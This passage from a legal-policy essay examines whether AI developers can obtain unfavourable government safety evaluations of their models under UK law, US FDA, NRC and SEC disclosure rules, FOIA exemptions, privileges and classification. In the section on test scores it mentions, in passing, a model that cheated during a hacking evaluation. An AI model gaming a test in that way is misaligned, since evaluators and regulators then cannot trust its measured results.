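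The bill would require officials and public authorities to volunteer the truth to inquiries, inquests and other investigations. Those who broke this duty could face up to two years in prison (Somers-Joce, 2025, *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour*). The duty would also cover some contractors and, through a secure process, the intelligence services.

The UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* would not give a developer a right to see evidence before a minister acts, and it would not replace the common-law duty of candour in judicial review or the approach in Tweed. The bill's new duty appears in a chapter headed "Inquiries and investigations". Clause 1 has the broader purpose of ensuring that officials act with candour "at all times". When a member of Parliament asked what the clause would mean for judicial review, the minister began by restating that purpose (Thomas-Symonds,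 2025, *Judicial Review*). A claimant could cite the clause, but a statement of purpose is weak support for a right to documents.

The bill could matter more after an AI disaster. If ministers set up a public inquiry, the testing office and its contractors might have to volunteer unused evaluations, but they would owe that duty to the inquiry, not to the developer.

### Freedom of information requests

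UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. No request is known to have led to the release of an unpublished evaluation, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which handles complaints, is not known to have ruled on a refusal.

The closest ruling is the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Someone had asked for information about the evaluation of pilots of AI tools for processing asylum applications. In June, the Commissioner allowed the Home Office to withhold the information under the exemptions for the formulation of government policy and for information provided in confidence.

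The national security exemption could be an even greater obstacle. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the Commissioner let the department, then UK AISI's parent, rely on that exemption to withhold information connected with the 2024 general election. The request did not concern AI tests, but an evaluation of hacking ability has a more obvious link to national security.

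The confidence exemption covers only information that an authority obtained from somebody else, so it would apply more readily to a contractor's report than to one by the institute's own staff. Once the government has made a policy decision, the policy exemption no longer covers the statistics that informed that decision. A requester could argue that a model's success rates are such statistics, although officials could still rely on the national security exemption.

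### Reports A, B and C

In a British version of the hypothetical case, a minister would order the developer to withdraw its model because of Report A. Unless the matter was too urgent, the minister would first have to give the developer at least the gist of the report. The developer could argue that it also needed the test settings and transcripts. The minister could not refuse disclosure merely because government employees had written the report, since it contains the factual findings behind the order, not just advice on what to do.

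Report B is harder to obtain before the decision, because it is not part of the case that the developer has to answer. Edwards is the developer's best authority, since the agency in that case had also read the reports and discounted them. The minister could reply that the developer, unlike the residents, already knows the subject and can test its safeguards itself. If the developer sues, the duty of candour should lead to disclosure of Report B, because the minister had it when making the decision and it bears directly on the safeguards. If the minister's lawyers only summarised it, the developer could ask for the full report under Tweed.

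Report C would probably stay secret unless the court case led to its disclosure. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal held that judges should not assume that a minister knows everything the department's officials know. The developer could argue instead that the minister breached the duty to make reasonable enquiries, which dates from Secretary of State for Education v Tameside (1977). That argument would be strongest if the minister knew that another office was testing the same model.

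The duty of candour might also cover Report C, because a minister cannot tell the judges that government testing supports the order while officials on the case know of a contrary result. It is less clear how far the minister's lawyers must search if the testing office belongs to another department.

The classified part of Report C could go before a judge in a closed hearing, which the developer and its lawyers could not attend. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, would represent the developer's interests but could not normally discuss the secret material with the developer. In an earlier ruling in the Bank Mellat case, the UK Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that it could hold such a hearing itself. It did so and concluded that the secret material made no difference to its decision.

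## US rules that require disclosure of unfavourable reports

Under LTV, American judges, unlike British judges, can't add procedures to an agency's decision about one company, but Congress and the agencies can. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) all have rules requiring officials to hand over documents that weaken their own case. Congress has also passed laws that let officials withhold their evidence from companies they consider a security risk. None of these rules was written for AI models, but a bill creating an AI regulator could copy any of them.

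### The FDA's hearing rule

When the FDA proposes to withdraw its approval of a drug, it publishes its grounds and gives the manufacturer 30 days to ask for a formal hearing. If the agency grants one, section 12.85 of the *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations applies. Before the agency announces the hearing, the director of the FDA centre responsible for the product must file every document in the centre's files that contains factual information on the disputed issues, "whether favorable or unfavorable to the director's position". The director must also sign a statement that the filing complies with the rule.

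This duty is easier to apply than the one in Brady, which requires a prosecutor to judge whether a document would help the defendant. The FDA director only has to decide whether a document contains facts and bears on the issues. The documents go into a public docket, with some protection for confidential material. *Disclosure in administrative or court proceedings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the FDA reveal in a hearing data that it would otherwise withhold from the public, but the FDA must limit the disclosure to the minimum necessary.

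The director can leave out lawyers' work, material prepared for the hearing, and internal memoranda that reflect the agency's deliberations. "Files" means only the centre's principal files on the subject, such as the application for the drug in question, so the director does not have to search the rest of the FDA.

The duty also applies to the company, which must file the unfavourable facts in its own records within 60 days of the hearing notice. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to publish its own worst test results along with the government's, and some developers would probably rather go without Report B than do that.

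A company that does not comply substantially and in good faith loses its right to a hearing. That penalty does little to deter the director, who does not need a hearing that the company requested. The presiding officer can exclude evidence that a party should have filed earlier, but this does not deter an official from hiding a document they never wanted to use. In practice, the company would have to ask the presiding officer to order disclosure or complain to a court afterwards.

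The biggest obstacle is getting a hearing. The company must show a genuine dispute of fact that "available and specifically identified reliable evidence" can settle, and the FDA can refuse a hearing if the dispute would not change its decision. A company therefore needs good evidence of its own before it can see the agency's. It also has to prove that its product is safe, even though the agency is proposing the withdrawal.

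Formal hearings are slow too. In October 2000 the FDA proposed withdrawing Baytril, an antibiotic for poultry, because it was making bacteria resistant to related drugs used in people. Farmers could use it until the withdrawal took effect in September 2005. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a hearing ended.

Congress wrote a separate rule for emergencies. If a drug is an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval immediately and offer the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. A similar rule for AI would let officials act within hours, as they did against Anthropic, but would then require them to disclose their files.

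A company can also ask for a hearing before a panel of scientists, called a Public Board of Inquiry, and help nominate its members. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of data and information by the participants* applies the same "favorable or unfavorable" duty to hearings before these boards. The FDA used one in 1980 to consider the sweetener aspartame. Such a board would probably suit both sides better than a judge in a dispute about token limits and transcripts.

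### Publishing disagreements among drug reviewers

When the FDA approves a drug, section 505(l) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 355(l)) requires it to publish the documents its reviewers produced. Congress added this requirement in 2007. The FDA must publish the documents within 30 days of approval if the drug has a new active ingredient, and otherwise within 30 days of receiving the third request for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

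The package of documents that the FDA publishes after approving a drug must include a summary review that notes disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. A senior official who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review. Neither managers nor the reviewer can change a scientific review once it is final. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, the published documents showed that the agency's statisticians had argued against approval.

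The FDA can redact trade secrets and anything else that the Freedom of Information Act exempts. Section 505(l) sets no penalty for a late or incomplete package, so anyone who wants a missing document would normally have to request it and sue.

If CAISI's testers had worked under this requirement in June 2026, the public could have learned whether they agreed with the order against Anthropic's models. But the requirement applies only when the FDA approves a drug, which is usually the outcome the manufacturer wanted. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the manufacturer a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. The agency kept these letters confidential for decades.

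The FDA began releasing these letters in 2025. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) argues that the agency should also reconsider its practice of not acknowledging that an application exists. The consumer group's complaint resembles one about the White House framework for AI models, which does not require anyone to disclose that a review took place.

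### The nuclear regulator's duty to disclose both sides

Hearings at the NRC often begin when people living near a proposed plant object to its licence. Under section 2.336 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *General discovery*, the NRC's staff must disclose relevant documents to the parties within 30 days after the hearing board grants a hearing, without waiting for a request. These include documents that provide "support for, or opposition to, the application".

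To be covered, a document must also "support the NRC staff's review", which presumably means that the staff used it in reaching their view. A test result that the reviewers read and rejected would probably count, but one in another office that they never read probably would not.

NRC staff can withhold privileged documents but must list them, with enough information for others to assess the claim of privilege. Such a list would help a developer a great deal. The hospitals in the District Hospital Partners case could not get one. NRC staff must also swear that their disclosure is complete and update it every month.

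If a party keeps failing to disclose, the board can dismiss an objection or the whole proceeding, deny the application, or allow fuller discovery against that party. These sanctions are more useful against an agency than the FDA's penalty, because the staff could lose the licensing action they support.

The NRC also has a procedure for access to sensitive unclassified information, such as details of a plant's security. A participant who needs the information can get access after passing criminal history and background checks, and must follow any protective conditions the board sets. A participant who fails the background check can ask for an independent review, which must normally end within 15 days of the staff's response. A similar procedure would let a developer's engineers examine hacking tasks that an agency could not safely publish. EU rules for AI fines, by contrast, give the unredacted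 file only to outside advisers.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to end most of its staff's disclosures. It argued in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the staff already post most of the documents online, that the applicant has to disclose the same material, and that the staff are neutral because they have no stake in the application. The proposal was part of a wider effort, ordered by President Trump, to speed up reactor licensing.

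The NRC proposed to keep the duty when it denies an application, because no other party would then have the staff's documents and the staff would no longer be neutral. A developer whose model an agency has restricted is in the same position as a denied applicant, because the agency has taken a side and only the agency has Reports B and C.

The final rule covers proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026, and the older version of section 2.336 still governs earlier ones. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, the final rule ends the staff's separate duty to compile a "hearing file" and lets participants leave out non-public drafts and certain internal communications. The article does not mention whether the final rule includes the proposal to limit the staff's other disclosures to denials.

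### The SEC's promise to follow Brady

The SEC, which polices the financial markets, can bring a case before its own hearing officers instead of in court. Under section 201.230 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Enforcement and disciplinary proceedings*), the accused person or company has a right to inspect and copy the investigators' documents. The Division of Enforcement must begin making them available within seven days of serving the order that opens the case.

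The documents include subpoenas, interview transcripts and everything the division obtained from people outside the SEC during the investigation. The division can withhold privileged documents, documents that would identify a confidential source and most internal writings by SEC employees, but the rule does not let it use these exceptions to withhold "material exculpatory evidence" contrary to Brady. The SEC thus accepted a broader duty to disclose than courts generally impose outside criminal cases.

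Investigators still decide which internal documents are exculpatory, although they are trying to win the case. A hearing officer can ask for a list of the withheld documents, or for the documents themselves, but does not have to. The European courts rejected the same arrangement in Solvay. The FDA's rule avoids most of this problem by covering every factual document in the relevant files.

The SEC's rule also gives the accused little help when investigators break it. The accused gets a new hearing only by showing that the missing document made a difference, which is hard to do when nobody outside the SEC has read it. The rule now matters less because the Supreme Court held in SEC v. Jarkesy (2024) that the agency must seek fines for securities fraud in court, where defendants can demand a jury. Defendants in court can also use ordinary discovery.

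| | FDA hearing rule | Drug review packages | NRC disclosure rule | SEC inspection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | FDA grants a formal hearing | FDA approves a drug | Board grants a hearing | SEC opens a case |
| Who gets the documents | The parties and the public | The public | The parties | The accused |
| Main exceptions | Internal deliberations, lawyers' work | Trade secrets and other FOIA-exempt material | Privileged documents, which staff must list | Internal writings, unless Brady requires disclosure |
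| Result of a breach | Loss of the hearing or exclusion of evidence | No penalty of its own | Sanctions up to dismissal | New hearing only if the breach mattered |

### Laws that restrict disclosure

By contrast, 10 U.S.C. 3252 lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from certain contracts without fully disclosing the reasons, if officials suspect the supplier of putting government systems at risk. To withhold the reasons, the Secretary must determine in writing that disclosing them would be riskier for national security. The department then tells the supplier only as much as it needs to carry out the exclusion, and the supplier cannot contest the exclusion in court or in a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract award. The department notifies congressional committees.

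Section 3252 does not remove the constitutional right to see evidence, and a department that uses the statute without following its procedures can still lose in court. In Anthropic v. Department of War, the government conceded that it had made procedural errors under the section.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which the Defense Department also excluded Anthropic, gives suppliers more protection. Under 41 U.S.C. 4713, an agency must normally notify a supplier before excluding it, disclose the information behind the recommendation as far as security and law enforcement allow, and give it 30 days to reply. If the agency head finds an urgent national security interest, the agency can give notice after the exclusion.

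A supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit under 41 U.S.C. 1327. The government gives the court only the information that the responsible official relied on, which is a narrower record than the ordinary one under the APA. The supplier receives the unclassified part, and the judges read the classified part without the supplier present.

There is a reasonable case for this secrecy, because an intelligence report on a supplier's links to a foreign government may come from an informant inside the company, and the company could use the report to identify that person. Test results rarely carry this risk, since the supplier already has the product the agency tested. The stronger reason to protect test results is that they may contain working attack methods, but the NRC's background checks and protective orders would often be enough of a safeguard for those.

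Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act (15 U.S.C. 2055(b)) protects manufacturers by restricting what the Consumer Product Safety Commission can disclose to the public. Before the commission publishes information that identifies a manufacturer, it must normally send the manufacturer a summary and allow at least 15 days for comments. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and its release is fair. A manufacturer that still objects can sue to stop publication. The commission can shorten the notice period if public safety requires it. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the procedure also applies to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

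This procedure would help an AI developer if an agency were about to publish a test with a mistake like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, because the developer could point out the mistake before customers read the headline. But it applies only when the agency plans to publish, so it would not help get Reports B and C published.

Section 6(b) can also keep the public from learning of a danger. In April 2019 Consumer Reports linked Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play baby sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using information the commission had released to the magazine by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled the product within days. If the commission had followed section 6(b) correctly, parents would probably have learned of the deaths later.

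### Reports A, B and C under two of these rules

The FDA's hearing rule and section 4713 differ most for the developer in the hypothetical case. Section 4713 covers only government purchasing, so this comparison assumes that the agency stopped buying the model because of Report A instead of ordering its withdrawal.

| | FDA hearing rule | Sections 4713 and 1327 |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | Disclosed, including the factual data | Information behind the decision, as far as security allows; the unclassified report after a lawsuit |
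| Report B | Disclosed | Probably not disclosed |
| Report C | Disclosed only if the testing office's files count | Not disclosed |
| When | Before the withdrawal, unless there is an imminent hazard | Before the exclusion, unless there is an urgent security interest |

The FDA's rule would clearly require the agency to disclose Report B, because a contractor's test results are factual information and the responsible staff had them in their files. The agency could withhold a memo in which an adviser told the official to ignore the report. Under section 1327, the agency could leave Report B out of the record on the ground that the official considered it but did not rely on it. The developer could argue that a decision is arbitrary if it ignores contrary evidence, but the developer would first have to know that the report existed.

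Disclosure of Report C depends on how the rule defines the agency's files. The testing office is separate from the office that made the decision, so its report would probably fall outside the FDA's definition, even if none of it were classified. To make an AI regulator disclose such reports, Congress would have to extend the duty to every office that tests models for the department. The search would be manageable because a department has few such offices and each would know which models it had tested. The classified part would need its own procedure, such as a summary for the developer or review by a judge.

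The FDA's rule works only if the developer gets a hearing, and an official may believe the danger is too urgent for one. A shorter version would require the agency to send the developer every unclassified evaluation of its model within a few days of an emergency order. That would not delay the order, and the developer would not have to guess what the government knows, as Anthropic had to in June.

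### The AI bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three bills before it that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in ways that would affect how much a developer needs the government's reports and how likely it is to get them.

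Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer's constitutional claim to an unreleased model is weak, so its right to see an unfavourable evaluation would depend almost entirely on the statute and the regulator's own rules. A formal refusal would at least give the developer a decision to challenge.

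The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would probably know about more of the tests, including some of their settings. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. A developer might want to see an unfavourable report but not want it published, since people suing the company could use it as evidence, so confidentiality terms would matter more than they do now.

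The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside auditors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary with the size of the developer. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of that version, has since revised the bill, and her version sets no binding federal safety standards. If developers hire the auditors themselves, they will have their own results to compare with a government report, but those results will not show them what a government tester found.

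The White House is also pushing companies to get outside audits. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included internal and external safety auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A White House group called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

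The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would write CAISI into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer says the bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability, so access to its reports would probably still depend on CAISI's agreement with each developer.

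If Congress passes any of these bills without its own rule on disclosure, the APA will still require some disclosure. Before an agency revokes a licence, section 558 normally requires it to give the holder written notice of the facts behind the decision and a chance to comply, unless public safety requires faster action. The notice may leave out the report those facts come from. If the new law requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing, the developer gets a trial-like procedure and may present evidence and, where necessary, question witnesses. In either case the developer could sue and obtain the agency's record, including Report B. However, Congress could remove these protections in a single clause, as it largely did for export controls.

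Any such law is unlikely to pass quickly. Democrats will control Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but the law firm considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department could adopt a regulation promising the unclassified evaluations to any company that receives an is-informed letter, much as the FDA, NRC and SEC wrote their own hearing rules. After Changji, though, the company might have trouble enforcing the regulation, and a future Commerce Secretary could repeal it. Developers would be safer if Congress wrote the duty into the export control statute and let courts enforce it.

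## Lawful grounds for withholding an evaluation

The disclosure rules of the FDA, the NRC and the SEC all make exceptions for certain internal or privileged documents, as does almost every other rule that could give a developer access to a government evaluation. A privilege is a legal right to keep a document out of a lawsuit. FOIA has nine exemptions, including Exemption 5, which covers internal government documents that are privileged in litigation. Most of these grounds can protect part of an evaluation, such as advice or attack code, but few can protect a whole set of test results.

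### The deliberative process privilege

The deliberative process privilege lets an agency withhold advice, opinions and recommendations that officials exchange before a decision. In the main case, NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck (1975), the retailer sought memos in which the National Labor Relations Board's top lawyer had told regional offices whether to bring cases. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memos that explained why the Board would not bring a case, because those memos settled the matter. It also held that an agency loses the privilege for a memo if it expressly adopts that memo as the explanation for its decision. An agency that cites an AI evaluation as the basis for an order would therefore struggle to call the evaluation privileged.

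The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA gives three reasons for the privilege: it encourages frank discussion between officials and their superiors, prevents the early release of policies still under discussion, and avoids confusing the public with reasons that were not the real grounds for a decision. The last reason fits Report B closely, because the official read the report and then acted on other grounds.

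In a lawsuit, a judge can override the deliberative process privilege and order an agency to produce a document if the other side needs it enough, but under FOIA a requester's need makes no difference. In United States v. Weber Aircraft (1984), companies that made ejection equipment wanted confidential statements that witnesses had given to Air Force crash investigators. The companies could not get the statements in the injured pilot's lawsuit, so they filed a FOIA request. The Supreme Court held that nobody can use FOIA to get around a privilege that protects documents in a lawsuit.

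Congress narrowed the deliberative process privilege in 2016. An agency may now use it to withhold a document from a FOIA requester only if the document is less than 25 years old and the agency reasonably foresees that releasing it would cause harm.

### Facts and shelved drafts

In July 1971 a Washington newspaper reported that President Nixon had received conflicting recommendations about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. Representative Patsy Mink and 32 House colleagues sued for the documents. The government set off the bomb that November, before the Supreme Court ruled on the dispute over nine documents in *EPA v. Mink* (1973). The justices held that a trial judge doesn't have to read every document to look for facts, since the government can sometimes prove in other ways that a document contains only advice. But they also said that an agency can't withhold facts merely because they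 appear in a memo alongside opinions. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), which quotes the ruling, factual material that can be separated from its context would generally be available.

Draft expert opinions get more protection. The EPA had proposed a rule on industrial plants' cooling-water intake pipes, which can trap and kill fish. Two federal wildlife agencies had to advise it on endangered species. In December 2013 their staff wrote drafts concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardize some species. The agencies' decision-makers didn't approve the drafts or send them to the EPA. The EPA later changed its proposal, and the wildlife agencies approved the new version.

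The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021) that the privilege protected them. The drafts were the staff's last word on the 2013 proposal, but only because the proposal went no further. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that judges should ask whether the agency treats a document as its final view. An agency can't hide a final decision by stamping it "draft". The Court also sent the case back for a decision on whether any parts of the drafts could be released separately. The Department of Justice advised agencies in *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling* that the decision introduced no new factors.

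Report C resembles those drafts if the testing office never finished it. If the office did finish it, the developer could argue that the report was the office's settled view. The government would reply that the office had no power to restrict the model, so its report could only be advice to someone who had that power. The Justice Department's guide supports this reply, citing several cases in which the privilege covered documents that never reached the decision-maker.

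However, the guide also stresses that a document must play some part in an agency's deliberations. The government may therefore have to choose between arguing that the testers' work had nothing to do with the order, which would keep Report C out of the administrative record, and arguing that the report was part of the deliberations behind the order. The more completely it proves the first, the harder it becomes to argue the second, and it would then have to identify some other decision that the testers were helping with.

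### Privileged documents and the court's record

If a FOIA requester sues over withheld documents, the agency normally has to list them and justify each exemption it claims, but in a suit under the APA it may not have to list the documents it withholds.

The main authority is Oceana v. Ross (2019). The conservation group Oceana had challenged the government's method for monitoring fish and other animals that commercial boats catch by accident, and it wanted a list of the internal documents left out of the record. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency didn't have to list deliberative documents because they are not part of the record. It reasoned that a court reviews the reasons an agency gave, and that internal debate is irrelevant to those reasons unless there is evidence of bad faith. The Ninth Circuit adopted the same approach in 2023.

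A developer that wants Report B should win if a judge rules on the point, because the contractor's measurements aren't advice. But the agency decides first, and if its lawyers wrongly label the whole report deliberative, they can leave it out without telling anyone.

### Whether a test score is a fact or a judgment

An agency could argue that a score such as "the model broke into the network in 3 of 10 attempts" is an opinion, even though it looks like a plain fact, because it depends on the testers' choices. These include the token limit and whether to count an attempt in which the model cheated.

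Courts have disagreed about a similar question. Officials statistically adjusted the 1990 census figures to correct for people the count had missed, but the Commerce Secretary decided not to use the adjusted figures. According to the Department of Justice's guide, the Eleventh Circuit treated the adjusted figures as opinion in 1992. The Ninth Circuit treated census data as fact that year and did the same in 2002 with statistical estimates from the 2000 census.

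The Ninth Circuit's view fits AI tests better. A tester who stops each attempt at 10 million tokens has made a judgment about how to measure the model, but hasn't advised anyone on what the government should do about it. If every choice of method turned a result into advice, hardly any scientific measurement would count as a fact. Still, agencies could cite some cases they have won. One judge let the Air Force withhold the technical scores it gave competing bidders, and another let the EPA withhold a draft computer model because the choice of data was still changing.

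Selecting facts can also be deliberative. The D.C. Circuit let the Justice Department withhold parts of a report on Kurt Waldheim, the former UN secretary-general, because staff had selected the facts that mattered for deciding whether to let him into the country, but ordered it to release a plain chronology of his military career. The Tenth Circuit declined to follow this reasoning in 2007. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, an agency could probably withhold a two-page memo on three results selected from fifty, but not the table with all fifty.

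| Part of an evaluation | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Transcripts and logs | Fact |
| Number of attempts and successes | Fact |
| Model version, tools and token limit | Fact, unless the method is still a draft |
| Statistical estimate, such as the length of task a model can complete | Disputed, like the census figures |
| Rating of how serious a jailbreak is | Mostly judgment |
| Recommendation to restrict the model | Judgment |

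### Reports by outside consultants

Exemption 5 covers only "inter-agency or intra-agency" documents, but since 1971 the D.C. Circuit has treated some reports by outsiders, such as contractors, as internal under a rule called the "consultant corollary". Agencies sometimes need experts they don't employ, and the judges wanted those experts to be able to speak as freely as staff.

The Supreme Court limited the consultant rule in Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users (2001). Several Native American tribes had sent the department documents about how to divide scarce water in the Klamath Basin. The department wanted to keep the documents confidential, but the Court held that they were not internal because the tribes were arguing for a larger share for themselves. It didn't decide whether the rule was valid, but observed that a consultant usually doesn't represent its own interests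 or another client's.

The D.C. Circuit turned that observation into a test in *American Oversight v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2024). A consultant can be paid and have strong views, but it must not have a stake in the outcome that keeps its advice from being disinterested. Two agencies had refused to release their communications with Republican members of Congress about repealing the Affordable Care Act. The judges ordered disclosure because the members had their own stake in the legislation, even though they shared the administration's goal. The ruling appears to have greatly narrowed the consultant rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *D.C. Circuit Limits FOIA's Consultant Corollary for Members and Staff*. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits apply a similar test, and the Sixth Circuit rejects the rule entirely.

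The contractor that wrote Report B would probably pass the D.C. Circuit's test if it sold only testing services. The agency still could not withhold the whole report, because it would have to separate the facts from the advice. A contractor partly owned by a rival developer, or hoping to sell its own safety product to the companies it tested, might fail the test, and the agency could then withhold none of its report under Exemption 5.

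Amazon's report on Fable 5 would be hard to call internal, even if officials had asked for it, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models, so it had a lot to gain or lose from any restriction. A report that UK AISI shared with CAISI raises a different problem because a foreign government is not a US agency. Courts have disagreed about whether messages from foreign governments can count as internal, but some of those messages would be exempt anyway because they are classified.

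### Experts hired for a lawsuit

Suppose the developer sues and the government's lawyers hire another team to test the model. If the team finds that the safeguards work well and the lawyers decide not to use that finding, they can probably withhold it.

Under Rule 26(b)(4)(D) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side ordinarily cannot question an expert whom the other side hired for the case but does not plan to call as a witness. The rule makes an exception for "exceptional circumstances", in which getting the same information another way is impracticable. In a Colorado case about a mudslide, a judge applied the exception to an engineer who had inspected the site before conditions changed. A developer would have trouble using the exception, because it has the model and can hire its own experts. It might succeed if the evaluators hired by the government's lawyers had used a model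 version or test environment that no longer existed.

The related work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The other side can get factual work product if it has a substantial need for it and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Judges almost never order the release of a lawyer's own thinking. Under FOIA, work product stays exempt even after the lawsuit ends.

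These rules exist because lawyers who had to hand over every bad result might avoid testing their own case. They also protect developers, who can drop an expert who finds their model dangerous without disclosing the finding. But if the government calls its expert as a witness, it must disclose the expert's report and the facts the expert considered. Its lawyers may not tell the judge that no test favourable to the developer exists if they know of one.

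Reports A, B and C don't qualify, because the government commissioned them before the order and for reasons other than a lawsuit. An agency that expects to be sued could have its lawyers commission the next evaluation to try to bring it under these rules. But judges usually ask whether the agency would have produced much the same document without the prospect of litigation, and an agency that regularly tests models before restricting them probably would have.

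### Classified evaluations and state secrets

FOIA's Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. In Mink, the Supreme Court held that judges could not inspect classified documents to separate out anything that wasn't secret. Congress reversed that holding in 1974. Judges may now read classified documents in private and decide whether officials classified them properly, but they usually accept the government's view of the danger of disclosure. The agency must also release any nonexempt part that it can reasonably separate.

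An official can't lawfully classify a report merely because it is embarrassing. President Obama's 2009 order on classification barred officials from using secrecy to hide mistakes or violations of the law. An agency also can't classify a favourable evaluation just because it contradicts the agency.

In a suit over an order, the government can show classified evidence to the judges alone. In 2004, the D.C. Circuit upheld the withdrawal of two Saudi pilots' American licences, partly on classified evidence the pilots never saw. This procedure at least lets somebody outside the agency read the report. But a judge is unlikely to notice that the evaluation's token limit was too low, and the developer's engineers are not there to point it out.

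The state secrets privilege goes further, because it removes the evidence from the case altogether. It comes from United States v. Reynolds (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died wanted the accident report. The Supreme Court let the government withhold it even from the judges. The head of the department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege, and the judge must be satisfied that there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets.

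The accident report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. The families asked the courts to reopen the case and lost, because details about the aircraft itself might have been sensitive in the early 1950s. Even so, the case shows the risk of accepting a secrecy claim about a safety investigation without reading the document.

If the government had relied on the classified part of Report C, it would want the judges to read that part and would choose private review. In the hypothetical case, nobody relied on Report C, so the government would lose nothing by claiming the state secrets privilege, while the developer could lose its best evidence. The judge could reduce this imbalance by insisting on reading the report before ruling on the claim, as judges now often do. This problem may become more common, since the June 2026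 executive order called for a classified process to benchmark hacking ability.

### Other companies' trade secrets

Suppose Report B also contains results for two unreleased models that rival companies lent to the contractor in confidence. The government can't sensibly withhold the developer's own secrets from the developer, but it has good reason to protect the rivals' secrets.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. FOIA's Exemption 4 lets the government withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside parties. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy. The agreements that developers sign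 with CAISI could easily contain such a promise.

A requester could argue that a test score is not information the government "obtained from" a company, because the testers produced it themselves. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning in 2010 to order the release of the Federal Reserve's records of its own emergency loans. The company would reply that the score reveals the abilities of a model it handed over in confidence. That argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for one that anyone can buy and test.

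The agency can usually solve this problem by deleting the rivals' results or replacing their names with letters. But a developer that wants to argue that the agency left an equally dangerous competitor on the market needs to know that "Model X" is already on sale. The agency could disclose that fact without naming the model, or a judge could allow only the developer's outside lawyers to see the name.

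### Reasons for secrecy and the replies to them

An evaluator has good reason to keep test questions private, since a developer could train its next model on them. But if the testers used the developer's ordinary remote interface, the developer's servers may already have recorded every prompt, unless the two sides agreed to turn off logging. Even if the questions are still secret, the agency can disclose the scores, the model version and the settings without revealing them. Transcripts are harder to release because they often contain the whole task.

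Officials also worry that findings will help attackers. This is a strong reason not to publish a working jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to hide it from the company that has to fix it. The developer already holds the model and has far better access to it than any criminal. The risk is greater if the test exposed a flaw in another company's software, because a leak would then hurt people outside the dispute. The agency could tell that company first and keep the details out of the developer's copy until the flaw is fixed.

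The deliberative process privilege is based on the concern about frankness. In the Sierra Club case, the Supreme Court accepted that officials will be less candid if every remark could end up in the news. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that wildlife staff already knew their draft opinions might become public, since the rules let a private company applying for a permit see them. The FDA has published its drug reviewers' disagreements for years. Evaluators may well be reluctant to write "our own director is wrong" in a document that the developer will read, but it is hard to see why they would record a different number of successful attacks. Where individual testers fear pressure, the agency can remove their names.

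Officials who must disclose every evaluation may commission fewer of them. An agency with one report damaging to a developer would have a reason not to ask for a second opinion. Congress could reduce this incentive by requiring a fixed set of tests before an agency imposes any restriction. Without such a requirement, a broad duty to disclose might leave a developer with less evidence in its favour than a narrow one would.

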